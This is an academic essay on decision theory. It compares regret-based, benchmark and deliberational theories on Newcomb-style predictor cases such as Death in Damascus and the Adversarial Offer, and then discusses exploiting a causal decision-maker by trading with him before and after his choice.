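A traveller who deliberates to equilibrium won't pay for Ahmed's coin. Several newer theories evaluate each act by how much better the alternative would have been, supposing she chose that act. She would have far more to regret if she went straight to Aleppo than if she paid a small fee, so under these theories she should pay. They also keep the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem. But under most of them, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer should still pay his dollar.

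### Comparing two acts by regret

An act can give the agent evidence both about what the world has already provided, such as a million dollars in a box, and about how much good the act will do compared with the alternatives. Gallow argues in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that EDT wrongly counts the first kind of evidence and CDT wrongly ignores the second.

For a choice between A and B, he works out how much better A is than B on the supposition that the agent chooses A, and how much better B is than A on the supposition that she chooses B. Call the difference A's lead over B:

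L(A, B) = [U(A | A) − U(B | A)] − [U(B | B) − U(A | B)].

If the lead is positive, she has reason to prefer A. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better than taking one, whichever she supposes she has chosen, so the lead of taking both is 1,000 − (−1,000) = $2,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't matter, because each bracket compares two acts under the same credences about the opaque box, and the million cancels out.

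The rule has more effect in unstable problems. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death correctly predicts 90% of the people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, her choice is worth 4 and Damascus would have been worth 6, a shortfall of 2. If she goes to Damascus, her choice is worth 1 and Aleppo would have been worth 9, a shortfall of 8. Aleppo has the smaller shortfall, so by this rule she should go there. Deliberation instead leaves her 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, at which point the two choices have equal expected value.

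Mary also gets a firm answer in the Murder Lesion problem. If she shoots, refraining would have been better by 14, but if she refrains, shooting would have been better by only 6. She should therefore refrain, as Egan wanted.

David James Barnett defends the same comparison of two acts, calling it graded ratifiability. He measures how far an act falls short instead of passing or failing it. *Tournament Decision Theory* (Podgorski 2022) also adopts the comparison, to express the ordinary thought that someone who will regret either choice should make the one she will regret less. Like the ratifiability test, all three theories avoid Levi's objection to act credences, and the agent's starting point makes no difference.

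### Wedgwood's benchmarks

*Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, by Ralph Wedgwood, starts from an exchange in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that people can decide only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood concludes that a decision maker should compare acts only within each state of the world, and that how good one state is compared with another should not affect the choice.

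He gives each state K a benchmark, b(K), and scores an act by how far its payoff lies above or below the benchmark. He then averages over the states, using their probabilities given the act:

W(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − b(K)].

Wedgwood's early draft left open how to set the benchmark. Critics usually discuss the version in which each state's benchmark is the average payoff of the available acts in that state, as the blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* does. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is then $500 above the benchmark in each state and taking one is $500 below it, so the agent takes both whatever the conditional probabilities are.

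In Wedgwood's version of the button that kills all psychopaths, pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, not pressing is worth 0, and the choice reveals for certain which kind of person the agent is. If she presses, the benchmark is −45 and she falls 45 below it. If she doesn't press, the benchmark is 5 and she falls 5 below it, so she should not press. Gallow's rule gives not pressing a lead of 80, twice the difference between those two scores. The lead is always twice the difference when there are two acts and the benchmark is an average, so the two theories agree in such cases.

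### A seller with only one box

Two options, buying and refusing, are enough to show how these theories apply to a seller who predicts the agent's choice. Suppose she offers the agent one box for $1. She has put $3 in it unless she predicted that the agent would buy it, and she is right about 75% of buyers and 75% of refusers.

Buying still has a conditional payoff of −$0.25. If he declines, the box probably holds money, and buying it would have been worth 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. His expected regret is therefore $0.25 if he buys and $1.25 if he declines. Because buying has $1 less expected regret, he should buy under the rule shared by Gallow, Barnett and Podgorski. He should also buy under benchmark theory, where buying scores −$0.125 and declining scores −$0.625.

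A more accurate seller doesn't put him off. If she is right with probability a, the lead of buying is

[3(1 − a) − 1] + [3a − 1] = 1,

whatever a is. Even if she never errs, the theories require him to buy. He is then certain, on the supposition that he buys, that he is paying a dollar for an empty box.

Deliberational CDT does slightly better. When the predictor is 75% accurate, the buyer ends up about 83% confident that he will buy. At that point buying and declining both have an expected value of zero, so the theory permits him to decline. The newer theories don't permit this.

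Defenders of these theories can correctly say that a refuser passes up more than a buyer throws away, but a policy of buying wouldn't collect that money, because the seller fills the box mainly for people who don't buy. In Mary's case the act with less regret also has the higher conditional payoff, which may be part of why the rule seems so sensible there. Podgorski discusses a problem in which the rule disagrees with EDT, but each act in that problem looks best once the agent has chosen it. In the single-box problem the rule also disagrees with EDT, but neither act looks best once chosen, and the intuition that the buyer should keep his dollar seems about as strong as the intuition that Mary shouldn't shoot.

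### Why three options are harder than two

With three acts, the agent compares all three under each of three suppositions. Adding up an act's value under every supposition gives the same answers as the lead when there are two acts, but Podgorski shows that this method fails for three.

He starts from a traveller who would much rather die in Aleppo, where his family lives, than in Damascus. Staying in Aleppo is worth 100 if Death is there and 1,100 if he isn't, while going to Damascus is worth 0 or 1,000. Death's predictions are almost infallible. The traveller would regret staying by 900 and leaving by 1,100, so he should stay. He then adds the option of going to Babylon, where Death's brother will torture and kill the traveller. If Death predicts that choice, Death spends the day in Aleppo. The payoffs across the three possible predictions now sum to 1,300 for Aleppo and 2,000 for Damascus,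 so the traveller should leave for Damascus, only because he could have gone to Babylon, which is far worse.

Podgorski then proves that no other way of scoring acts can solve the problem completely. Suppose each act gets an overall score, and adding a third act never changes how two others compare. Then the comparison between A and B can depend only on U(A | A) and U(B | B).

To see why, take any acts A and B, and add an act C. Suppose that A and C have the same value if the agent chooses A, and that both have that same value if she chooses C. A and C must then have the same score, so they must compare with B in the same way. But the value of C if she chooses B, and the value of B if she chooses C, can be anything, so those values can't affect how C compares with B.

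U(A | A) is the conditional payoff of A, so EDT is the only sensible theory left. Anyone who wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has to let a third act matter or give up scoring acts on one scale.

Barnett gives up the single scale. On his view, as Gallow reports it, the agent prefers A to B whenever she would prefer A with nothing else on offer. Her preferences can then go round in a circle. In Gallow's example, a predictor who is right 80% of the time prepares three boxes:

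| Predicted choice | Where she puts the money |
|---|---|
| P | $50 in R |
| Q | $150 in P |
| R | $100 in Q |

P leads Q by 115, Q leads R by 80, and R leads P by 15. Gallow thinks it is irrational to prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. His agent lists her reasons from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a circle with those above it. She accepts P over Q and Q over R, rejects R over P, and chooses P. When reasons are equally strong, she may choose any act that ranks first under at least one admissible ordering of them. The procedure comes from a voting system in which the strongest majorities take precedence.

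Podgorski treats the acts as players in a tournament and asks only which act beats which. Several rules could pick the winners, and he illustrates his theory with the top cycle, the smallest group of acts whose members each beat every act outside the group. P, Q and R are all in the top cycle, so the agent may take any of them, even though P has a conditional payoff of $15 and R only $5.

Wedgwood's formula already applies to any number of acts. But with three or more, the choice of benchmark can change the verdict.

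### The envelope, the coin and the dollar

The envelope in the Frustrater, the coin in Ahmed's case and declining the seller's offer have something in common. Each is worth the same amount, s, whatever the prediction was. Call such an act S, and let B be one of the risky acts. S's lead over B is

L(S, B) = 2s − U(B | B) − U(B | S).

The safe act therefore wins only if s is greater than the average of what the risky act yields for agents who choose it and what it would have yielded for agents who play safe.

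In the next table, the Frustrater's predictions are 90% accurate, Death's are 99% accurate, and the seller's are 75% accurate. The coin in the Death case costs 1. Errors are split evenly among the other possible predictions, and if Death predicted the coin, he is equally likely to have gone to either city.

| | Safe act | Risky act, if chosen | Risky act, if the agent plays safe | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
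| Frustrater | $40 | $7.50 | $50 | $28.75 |
| Dicing with Death | 49 | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Adversarial Offer | $0 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0.69 |

The envelope and the coin each beat both of their rivals. In the offer, each box beats declining, and the boxes tie with each other. These comparisons form no cycle, so it makes no difference that Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski treat cycles differently. Gallow always ranks an act that loses every comparison last, and in a tournament such an act is impermissible. These theories therefore rank declining the offer and keeping the dollar last.

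Each box is also worth the midpoint of 69 cents to a buyer who has deliberated to equilibrium. With evenly split errors, B1 is as likely to be full for someone who takes B2 as for someone who declines, so averaging people who take B1 with people who decline gives the same number as averaging them with people who take B2.

The result holds however the seller's errors about refusers are distributed. Even if all those errors were predictions of B1, B1 would beat declining by $1.00, and B2 would beat it by more. The result also holds if she predicts perfectly, in which case the midpoint is 50 cents.

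For benchmark theory, the three states in the offer have different averages. If the seller predicted a purchase, the three acts pay −$1, $2 and $0, an average of 33 cents. If she predicted a refusal, they pay $2, $2 and $0, an average of $1.33. With evenly split errors, the scores are

W(B1) = 0.75 × (−4/3) + 0.125 × 5/3 + 0.125 × 2/3 ≈ −0.71,

W(decline) = 0.75 × (−4/3) + 0.25 × (−1/3) ≈ −1.08.

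If the seller had always predicted the other box when she was wrong about a buyer, buying would score about −0.58. Either way, the buyer should buy. With evenly split errors, he should buy at any accuracy below 100%, and at 100% the scores are equal.

The verdict changes if the benchmark is the best payoff available in each state. That payoff is always $2, so subtracting it leaves the order of the conditional payoffs unchanged. Declining scores −2 and buying scores −2.25. The buyer declines whenever the seller is right more than two thirds of the time, which is exactly when the seller would profit from a sale.

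Podgorski describes a slightly different benchmark theory, which sets the standard for each act using the expected values of all the acts on the supposition that the agent chooses that act. If the standard is the average of these values, the theory agrees with Wedgwood's version. If it is the highest value, the agent minimises her largest regret over the whole menu. With evenly split errors, the buyer's largest regret is $1.875 for buying a box and $1.625 for declining, so he declines.

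Here, too, he declines whenever her accuracy is above two thirds. But suppose that whenever she was wrong about a buyer, she had predicted the other box, while her errors about refusers were still split evenly between the two boxes. His largest regret would then be 6a − 3 after buying and 0.5 + 1.5a after declining. He would decline only if her accuracy were above 7/9, or about 78%, so a seller who was right 75% of the time could sell him a box.

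| | Frustrater | Dicing with Death | Adversarial Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded ratifiability (Barnett) | Envelope | Pay | Buy |
| Gallow's rule | Envelope | Pay | Buy |
| Tournament theory, top cycle | Envelope | Pay | Buy |
| Benchmark: average payoff in each state | Envelope | Pay | Buy |
| Benchmark: best payoff in each state | Envelope | Pay | Decline |
| Smallest regret over the whole menu | Envelope | Pay | Decline |

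The theories disagree about the coin when the fee is higher. Against a 99% accurate Death, a traveller who follows the rule shared by Gallow, Barnett and Podgorski pays up to 24.5 for the coin, half of what she would pay under EDT. At a fee of 30, she refuses and goes straight to a city, where she has a 1% chance of surviving, even though people who pay average 20 and people who refuse average 1. Under benchmark theory, she pays up to 49, as under EDT, whether the benchmark is the average or the best payoff.

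Minimising the largest regret over the menu makes the opposite mistake. A traveller who pays for the coin regrets only the fee, while one who goes straight to a city regrets not having gone to the other, which would have been 98 better. She would therefore pay 60 for the coin, which leaves her with an average of −10, worse than facing Death without paying.

### Money that no refuser collects

Benchmark theory with average payoffs handles the Frustrater and the coin well because the benchmark doesn't vary between the relevant states. Borchert observed that the options in the Frustrater total $140 whatever the prediction. When the benchmark is constant, the theory ranks acts as EDT does. The benchmark does vary in the seller's offer, because she puts twice as much money in the boxes when she predicts that the agent will refuse, which raises the benchmark that a refuser has to meet.

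Suppose she divided the $3 between the boxes instead, with $1.50 in each, as the Frustrater does with her $100. The average payoff would be 33 cents in every state, and under benchmark theory the buyer should decline. Under the rule that compares acts in pairs, he should still buy, but only by a narrow margin. The midpoint would be about three cents.

These theories therefore give the seller a new way to influence the buyer. She can make declining look worse by adding money to the boxes when she predicts that he will decline. If she is right, he takes no box and she keeps the money. Under EDT, this money doesn't affect the value of declining, which pays $0 whatever the boxes contain.

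The two rules under which he declined are no safer. Suppose that she puts $3.50 in each box if she predicts that he will decline, but still puts $3 in the other box if she predicts that he will buy one. Declining now scores −2.375 and buying −2.25 when the benchmark is the best payoff in each state. His largest regret is $2.00 if he declines and $1.875 if he buys. He therefore buys under both rules. At 75% accuracy with evenly split errors, she pays out 0.125 × $3 + 0.125 × $3.50, or about 81 cents a sale, and keeps the remaining 19 cents.

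The seller can lose sales by putting too little money in the boxes when she predicts a refusal. With only 84 cents in each box, she could still tempt a causal buyer. But a buyer who compares regrets would lose 52 cents by buying and pass up half a cent by declining, so he would keep his dollar. To sell to him, she has to put in more than $1.43.

### Which benchmark?

If the benchmark is the average, the verdict depends on how many acts there are. Suppose the shop has six exits and the buyer counts leaving by each as a separate act, while the seller treats all refusals alike. The extra acts all pay $0 and pull every average towards zero. Declining then scores about −0.41 and buying −0.42, so the buyer should leave, although he should buy if there are only five exits.

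A benchmark theorist could reply that acts should count separately only if they differ in ways the agent cares about. She would then need a rule for counting them that doesn't depend on how the choice is described. Gallow proves that adding a copy of an existing act never changes his theory's verdict on the others. CDT lacks this property if the agent starts out thinking that all her acts are equally likely, because having five roads to Aleppo then raises her credence that she will end up there.

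Podgorski objects that there seems to be no principled reason to choose one benchmark over another, and that an average benchmark can recommend an act that is never better than any alternative. He returns to the traveller who prefers to die in Aleppo and adds the option of going to Babylon, which is worth −1 whatever Death predicted. If Death predicted Babylon, Aleppo and Damascus are also worth −1. Death is again almost infallible. Aleppo falls about 266 below its benchmark and Damascus about 366, while Babylon meets its own exactly, so the theory recommends Babylon.

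Wedgwood answers by leaving out dominated acts before calculating the benchmark, on the grounds that they don't deserve serious consideration. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, since a follower of EDT could also get the causal answer in Newcomb's problem by first discarding the dominated act. He adds, following R. A. Briggs, that if Babylon is even slightly better than the other cities in one state, it is no longer dominated, and the theory recommends it again.

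The repair doesn't help the buyer anyway. Neither box beats declining in every state, so he has no dominated act to exclude.

Gallow's theory also has trouble with dominance. In Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater, pressing a button with the right hand always pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, but the predictor foresees right-handed choices much better. Pressing black with the right hand leads pressing black with the left by only 10, while pressing white with the left hand leads pressing black with the right by 70. The leads form a cycle, so Gallow's agent keeps the stronger reasons and uses her left hand, as Spencer and Wells recommend.

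He accepts this result. He argues that every act in the problem is dominated by another, so being dominated needn't rule an act out. He compares the agent to a person whom God offers any finite number of days in heaven. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better, but that can't make every answer irrational. The comparison is not exact, because she has infinitely many numbers to choose from and the agent has only four acts.

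The top cycle contains all four acts, so tournament theory permits either hand. Podgorski can guarantee that a dominated act is permissible only if the act that dominates it is also permissible. He accepts that a third option can sometimes make a dominated act permissible, and argues that permitting a dominated act is much less strange than requiring one.

### Can it be irrational to choose what you know is best?

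Jack Spencer objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it can't be irrational for someone to choose an act she knows is her best. One of Podgorski's examples shows the conflict. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take box A, the predictor put $10,000 in it. If the predictor predicted that she would take box B, the predictor put $1,000 in it and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account.

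If the agent takes A, A is $10,000 better than B, and if she takes B, B is $1,000 better than A. Under the rule, she should take A because its advantage is larger. Yet if she takes B, she can be practically certain as she does so that A would have left her $1,000 worse off, so it is hard to see what mistake she is making.

Podgorski suggests an amendment for anyone who shares this reaction. If each of two acts would look at least as good as the other once chosen, both are permissible. The agent compares regrets only if neither would. This amendment satisfies the platitude in the example above, but it has a drawback in another of Gallow's cases, which he takes from Skyrms.

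The agent chooses one of three shells, F, G or H, and the predictor is perfect. F always hides $1. If the predictor foresaw F, G and H are empty. If it foresaw G or H, that shell hides $9 and the other of the two hides $10. F is the only ratifiable act, but Gallow's rule ranks it last, which he regards as a merit. With the amendment, F ties with each of the others, because in a choice between F and G, each would look best once chosen. A tournament theorist would then have to permit the agent to choose F and get $1, although agents who choose G or H get $9.

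Spencer's objection doesn't show whether the buyer should buy or decline. None of the buyer's acts is ratifiable, so he can't know, while choosing one, that it is the best he could do. The amendment doesn't change the verdict either, because it applies only when both acts in a comparison would look good once chosen.

### Giving up the sure-thing principle

The new theories are stable, meaning that their advice doesn't change as the agent changes her mind about what she will do. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow says he wants this stability because, under orthodox CDT, an agent can lose her permission to choose an act as soon as she uses it. He takes this to mean that she never really had permission.

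He then shows what a theory gives up for stability. The sure-thing principle, which he adapts from Leonard Savage, concerns an event that the agent's choice doesn't affect. If two acts are equally rational supposing the event doesn't happen, she may ignore that possibility and compare them supposing it does. A weaker version applies only when the acts would have the same outcome if the event didn't happen. Orthodox CDT satisfies both versions.

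A variation on Death in Damascus shows how the newer theories violate even the weak principle. Suppose Death never errs and survival is worth 100. The two cities are tied. Now suppose an earthquake may destroy both cities and kill the traveller wherever she is. Going to Aleppo doesn't cause earthquakes, but half of the people who go there face one, and nobody who goes to Damascus does. If there is an earthquake, her choice makes no difference, and if there isn't, the cities are tied. By the weak principle, they should still be tied.

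But someone who goes to Aleppo now has only a 50% chance of having missed a safe city, so her expected regret is 50. In Damascus it is still 100. So under the shared rule she should go to Aleppo, because going there is evidence of a disaster that would make her choice pointless. This looks uncomfortably like the interest in welcome news that Gallow criticises in EDT. On EDT itself the cities are tied, since she dies in either.

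Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory can avoid such results. He assumes that a risk-neutral agent treats a known payoff the same as an expected payoff of equal size, and that an act is irrational if every alternative is certain to bring more than that act ever could. Together with the weak principle, the first assumption lets him add or remove harmless states like the earthquake. He can then turn any two-act problem in which each act makes the other look better into a symmetrical one. A stable theory must therefore treat the acts as tied, however unequal the regrets were in the original problem.

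The full principle then produces a contradiction. If we add to a symmetrical problem a small chance, unaffected by the choice, of a state in which A is certain to do better than B, the full principle makes A the better act. But each act still makes the other look better, so the acts must also be tied. To rule out the weak principle, he needs the stronger assumption that adding a hopeless act to the menu should never make another act rational.

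The deliberational theories don't avoid the loss. Arntzenius's theory counts as stable because its advice depends on every equilibrium, not just the one the agent would reach from her present credences. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories don't count as stable, because their advice can vary with the agent's starting credences, but Gallow notes that they violate the principle too.

A causal theorist may take this as a reason to keep the principle and accept instability. Gallow's result doesn't require her to do so, and he leaves the choice open. A theory can imply that Mary should refrain only if it gives up the principle, because even the weak version would make her two acts tie. The same holds for the buyer who faces a single box. If a stable theory kept the weak principle, buying and declining would tie, so he would be permitted to decline and keep his dollar. On the theories that weigh his regrets,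 he should buy.

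## What can be extracted by trading before and after the choice?

A buyer who deliberates to equilibrium expects, while he is choosing, to gain 50 cents from his purchase. The day before, he would have expected to lose 25 cents, and he will expect that loss again once he has paid. These figures assume that whenever the seller is wrong about someone who buys a box, she had predicted the other box. People who can foresee these changes in his valuation may be able to profit by trading with him at different times.

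### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer build such a trade from the Adversarial Offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she won't offer them if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and she hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay the $0.20.

If he refuses both offers, he keeps all his money. But he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, although he may not know which. He can't make Tuesday's choice on Monday, so he treats it as an uncertain event and considers how likely it is to match the prediction. If the seller predicted B1, he will take B1 with probability 3/4 and lose $1, and take B2 with probability 1/4 and gain $2. His expected loss is $0.25, and it is the same if she predicted B2. Paying on Monday loses him only $0.20, so under CDT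 he pays.

In the original offer, the buyer loses money only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about what he should expect. Here he ends up 20 cents poorer whatever the boxes contain. This is a Dutch book, a set of trades that the agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. The seller makes a certain 20 cents, slightly less than the 25 cents she would make on average if he turned her down on Monday.

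Deliberating on Monday doesn't stop him from paying. Whether he pays is no evidence about what the seller predicted, so as he leans towards paying, the value of paying stays at −$0.20 and the value of not paying stays at −$0.25. His credence that he will pay therefore rises to 1. Paying is also ratifiable, unlike any of his options on Tuesday.

For the result to hold, the buyer has to know the rules and expect to follow CDT on Tuesday, because someone who expected to decline would have no reason to pay. He also has to be unable to bind himself to refuse, since doing so would save him the 20 cents. If the seller were going to make the prediction on Monday night, a buyer who couldn't bind himself would still pay, but a causal theorist could object that he had lost his influence over the boxes between his two decisions. The theorist can't make this objection when the prediction is made on Sunday,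 before both decisions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the loss to Tuesday's purchase. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents. A buyer who followed the rule shared by Gallow, Barnett and Podgorski would pay too, because he would also expect to buy a box. Someone who will decline to buy on Tuesday, for example because he follows Weirich's version of ratificationism, keeps his 20 cents.

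Schwarz denies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that CDT permits this loss. In the version of CDT he prefers, an agent may choose only a ratifiable act, so the buyer should remain undecided on Tuesday. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit, so he shouldn't pay on Monday and will do better than a follower of EDT. If the seller can foresee it, indecision isn't stable either. Schwarz thinks that not buying is still intuitively better than buying, but he could understand the view that no option is either permitted or forbidden. In that case, a buyer who thinks he will buy a box should pay the 20 cents.

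This answers the charge that the theory endorses both steps, but it doesn't protect the buyer, because the seller has studied his habits and can predict how his indecision will end. On Schwarz's version, he has only an intuition in favour of declining. Joyce's version allows him to pick either box, so it does permit both the purchase he expects to make and the payment that prevents it.

### Selling the box back

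The seller could instead offer to buy a box back after the purchase. Once the buyer has paid for it, he values it at 75 cents, so he would accept an offer of 80 cents and lose 20 cents without looking inside.

The ticket in *Death in Damascus*, which costs the traveller $1 and pays $11 if she survives, allows a similar trade. At equilibrium she values it at $5.50, so she buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she is certain that Death is there, and she will sell the ticket back for a cent, leaving the merchant with a profit of 99 cents.

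The merchant gains from buying the ticket back only if Death can be wrong, since otherwise he would keep the whole dollar anyway. If Death is right 99% of the time, the ticket is worth 11 cents to the traveller after she has chosen. The merchant can offer her 12 cents for it and keep 88 cents, with no risk of owing her $11.

Both schemes work only if the agent does not foresee the later trade. A buyer who knows that he will be able to return the box for 80 cents also knows that he will return it. Buying either box is then worth −$0.20 whatever he believes about the prediction, and declining is worth $0, so he declines, and declining is now ratifiable. Similarly, the traveller won't pay $1 for a ticket that she expects to sell for a cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer put their extra trade before the offer for this reason.

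Foresight doesn't stop the buyer from paying to opt out, because he reasons backwards from the last decision he will face. When he can return the box, that decision is whether to return it, and knowing that he will makes buying pointless. In the opt-out case, the last decision is whether to buy a box. He will buy one because no later trade discourages him, and he foresees this on Monday, so he pays to opt out.

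| What the buyer knows he will be offered | What he does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes | Buys one | Loses $0.25 on average |
| The boxes, then an 80-cent refund | Declines the boxes | $0 |
| The opt-out, then the boxes | Pays to opt out | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| The opt-out, then the boxes, then an 80-cent refund | Declines everything | $0 |

A refund that he knows about in advance therefore protects him from both the original offer and the opt-out.

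But a trade after the choice can still exploit an agent who foresees it if she cannot avoid the first stage. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow shows that causal theorists will sometimes pay to change a choice they have just made. In a version he discusses with Schwarz in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, an agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A perfect predictor foresaw which box she would end up with, left it empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the one before.

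Suppose she has taken A, and let x be her credence that she will keep it. If the predictor foresaw that she would keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If he foresaw that she would swap, A holds the bill and B is empty. So

U(keep A) = 100x − 100,

U(swap for B) = 100x − 60.

Swapping is $40 better whatever x is, so she pays $60 for an empty box. Because the predictor foresaw the swap, keeping A would have cost her $100. But she would have been $60 better off if she had taken B first and kept it. An agent who is predicted to keep her first box, and does, loses nothing. Knowing all this in advance doesn't help, because swapping will look better whichever box she takes. Ratificationism and the newer theories that compare regrets also recommend swapping, as CDT does, because it is better whether she supposes that she will swap or that she won't.

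Schwarz's reply again depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor can't tell how the agent's indecision between the three boxes will end, then once she has taken a box, she should regard all three predictions as equally likely and keep the box. If the predictor can tell, Schwarz agrees that she has to swap, and he finds the case worrying.

### Two Rooms

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice to the Frustrater to make a case called Two Rooms (sometimes Two Doors). An agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. In Room 2 she could take the envelope, which she knows contains $40.

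If she follows CDT, she also knows that she would take one of the boxes instead. If the Frustrater is almost never wrong, she would almost certainly get nothing. Spencer works out another example with a less reliable Frustrater, in which she expects $26 from Room 2. Either way, she enters Room 1 and gives up $5 she could have had for certain.

Spencer thinks this violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent who knows that some particular option in one decision would yield a given sum prefers that decision to one in which every option yields less. He defends the principle on the grounds that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. It doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly, since they may need protection from their own later choices. Spencer accepts that someone who knows she will follow CDT in Room 2 is right to stay out,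 but he argues that her disposition to follow it there is a mistake, because a rational agent would never need such protection.

Solomon answers that a risk-averse causal theorist can take the envelope, so she expects $40 from Room 2 and enters it. This works for someone who is certain to take the envelope, but not for the deliberator in Solomon's own example. Against a Frustrater who is right 90% of the time, that deliberator ends up only about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. If her credences match what she will do, she has about a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. With Solomon's risk function, Room 2 is then worth about $30 to her, so she still takes the $35.

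The risk-averse buyer does even worse on Monday. Deliberation would leave him about 21% confident that he will decline on Tuesday, and he will probably lose a dollar if he buys. With the same risk function, he values facing the offer at about −$0.76, so he would pay up to about 76 cents to avoid it, while a risk-neutral buyer would pay at most 25 cents.

Solomon concedes that causal theorists who think risk aversion is irrational can't use his answer. They might treat Two Rooms as another case in which CDT gives inconsistent advice at different times, and argue that such inconsistency is not a serious fault.

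### Can the difference between Monday and Tuesday be justified?

Causal theorists already accept some inconsistency over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined an agent, CDT recommends that she pay to commit herself to taking one box, but afterwards it recommends taking both. Few decision theorists count this as an objection to CDT, because the commitment would affect what is in the opaque box only if she made it before the examination.

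Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence and point out that EDT needs a similar one. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Before seeing inside, a follower of EDT would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the large prize is there. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both.

In each case, something happens between the two decisions that gives the agent a reason to value her options differently. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer has had no influence over the boxes since Sunday, and he learns nothing new about them before he chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his valuation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

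Newcomb's problem doesn't produce this disagreement once the prediction has been made. If the predictor made it on Sunday, a causal theorist who will choose on Tuesday already thinks on Monday that taking both boxes will bring her $1,000 more than taking one, so she has no reason to pay to stop herself from taking both.

A causal theorist can reply that there is an important change in what the buyer controls. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the view that an agent controls only her present act, so she should treat her later acts as she would treat another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. On this view, the buyer can't do anything on Monday to make himself decline on Tuesday, so he is right to pay the 20 cents. Gallow similarly calls the loss of agents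 who can't bind themselves an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons, in which a series of rational acts leads to a predictably bad result.

A case that Spencer adapts from Arif Ahmed supports this defence. An agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would take it alone, and a debt of $50 otherwise. Before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong.

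She would be certain to gain $25 if she took one box and bet that the predictor was wrong. But if she begins with even credence in the two predictions and thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, she will take both boxes, then bet that the predictor was right, and be certain to lose $15. The table gives the causal expected utility of each course of action, calculated first from her beliefs when she chooses the boxes and then from her beliefs when she bets.

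| | Bets that the predictor was right | Bets that the predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Takes both | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent at two times. Taking both boxes at the first stage is better whichever bet she will make, and betting at the second stage that the predictor was right is better whichever boxes she took. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either choice, so he doesn't think that a certain loss over time is enough to refute CDT. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, draws the opposite conclusion from such cases. He blames the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the acts she is considering, which makes evidence that an observer can see irrelevant or invisible to her.

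However, Spencer shows that the defence doesn't carry over to Two Rooms. If the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, entering Room 2 and taking a particular box is worth $50 to her both before and after she enters. Entering and taking the envelope is worth $40 at both times, and Room 1 is worth $35. She ranks every course of action that includes Room 2 above Room 1 throughout, so a conflict between her earlier and later selves can't explain why she stays out.

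The opt-out has the same structure. On Monday, the buyer values refusing to pay and then taking either box at $0.50, refusing and then declining both boxes at $0, and paying at −$0.20. He will assign the same values on Tuesday. He pays on Monday only because refusing doesn't determine which box he will take, and he knows that whichever box he picks will probably be empty.

Schwarz rejects the comparison with the commons even for Gallow's swap, because at both stages the agent cares only about her total payoff. But shared aims may not rule out a conflict. The agent in Ahmed's case also wants the same thing throughout, and her two stages conflict because her beliefs change. Schwarz suggests that the swap is more like Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a bill in the box that a causal theorist initially takes but leaves that box empty for a follower of EDT, so the causal theorist faces a worse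 choice at the second stage. This explanation doesn't apply to the buyer, since people who decline on Tuesday take nothing from the boxes.

The causal theorist therefore has to defend the special treatment of present choices directly. She can say that on Tuesday the buyer is choosing between particular boxes, and that knowing he will probably pick an empty one doesn't tell him which to avoid. This explains why he buys on Tuesday. It also means that on Monday he pays 20 cents to prevent a purchase that she thinks would be rational on Tuesday, even though he will learn nothing new by then and could decline for free.

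## Does binding oneself before the prediction help?

The buyer pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer because he can't bind himself, that is, irrevocably fix Tuesday's choice in advance. Suppose he could, for example by signing a contract that his bank would enforce or by leaving his money with a friend who would follow written instructions. Whether this protects him depends on whether he does it before or after the seller makes her prediction on Sunday.

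### Saturday and Monday

If the buyer doesn't bind himself on Saturday, he expects to pick a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. If he binds himself to decline, he loses nothing, so under CDT he would pay up to 25 cents to do so. He would pay up to 75 cents to bind himself instead to choose a box by tossing a coin the seller can't predict, because that turns an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 50 cents.

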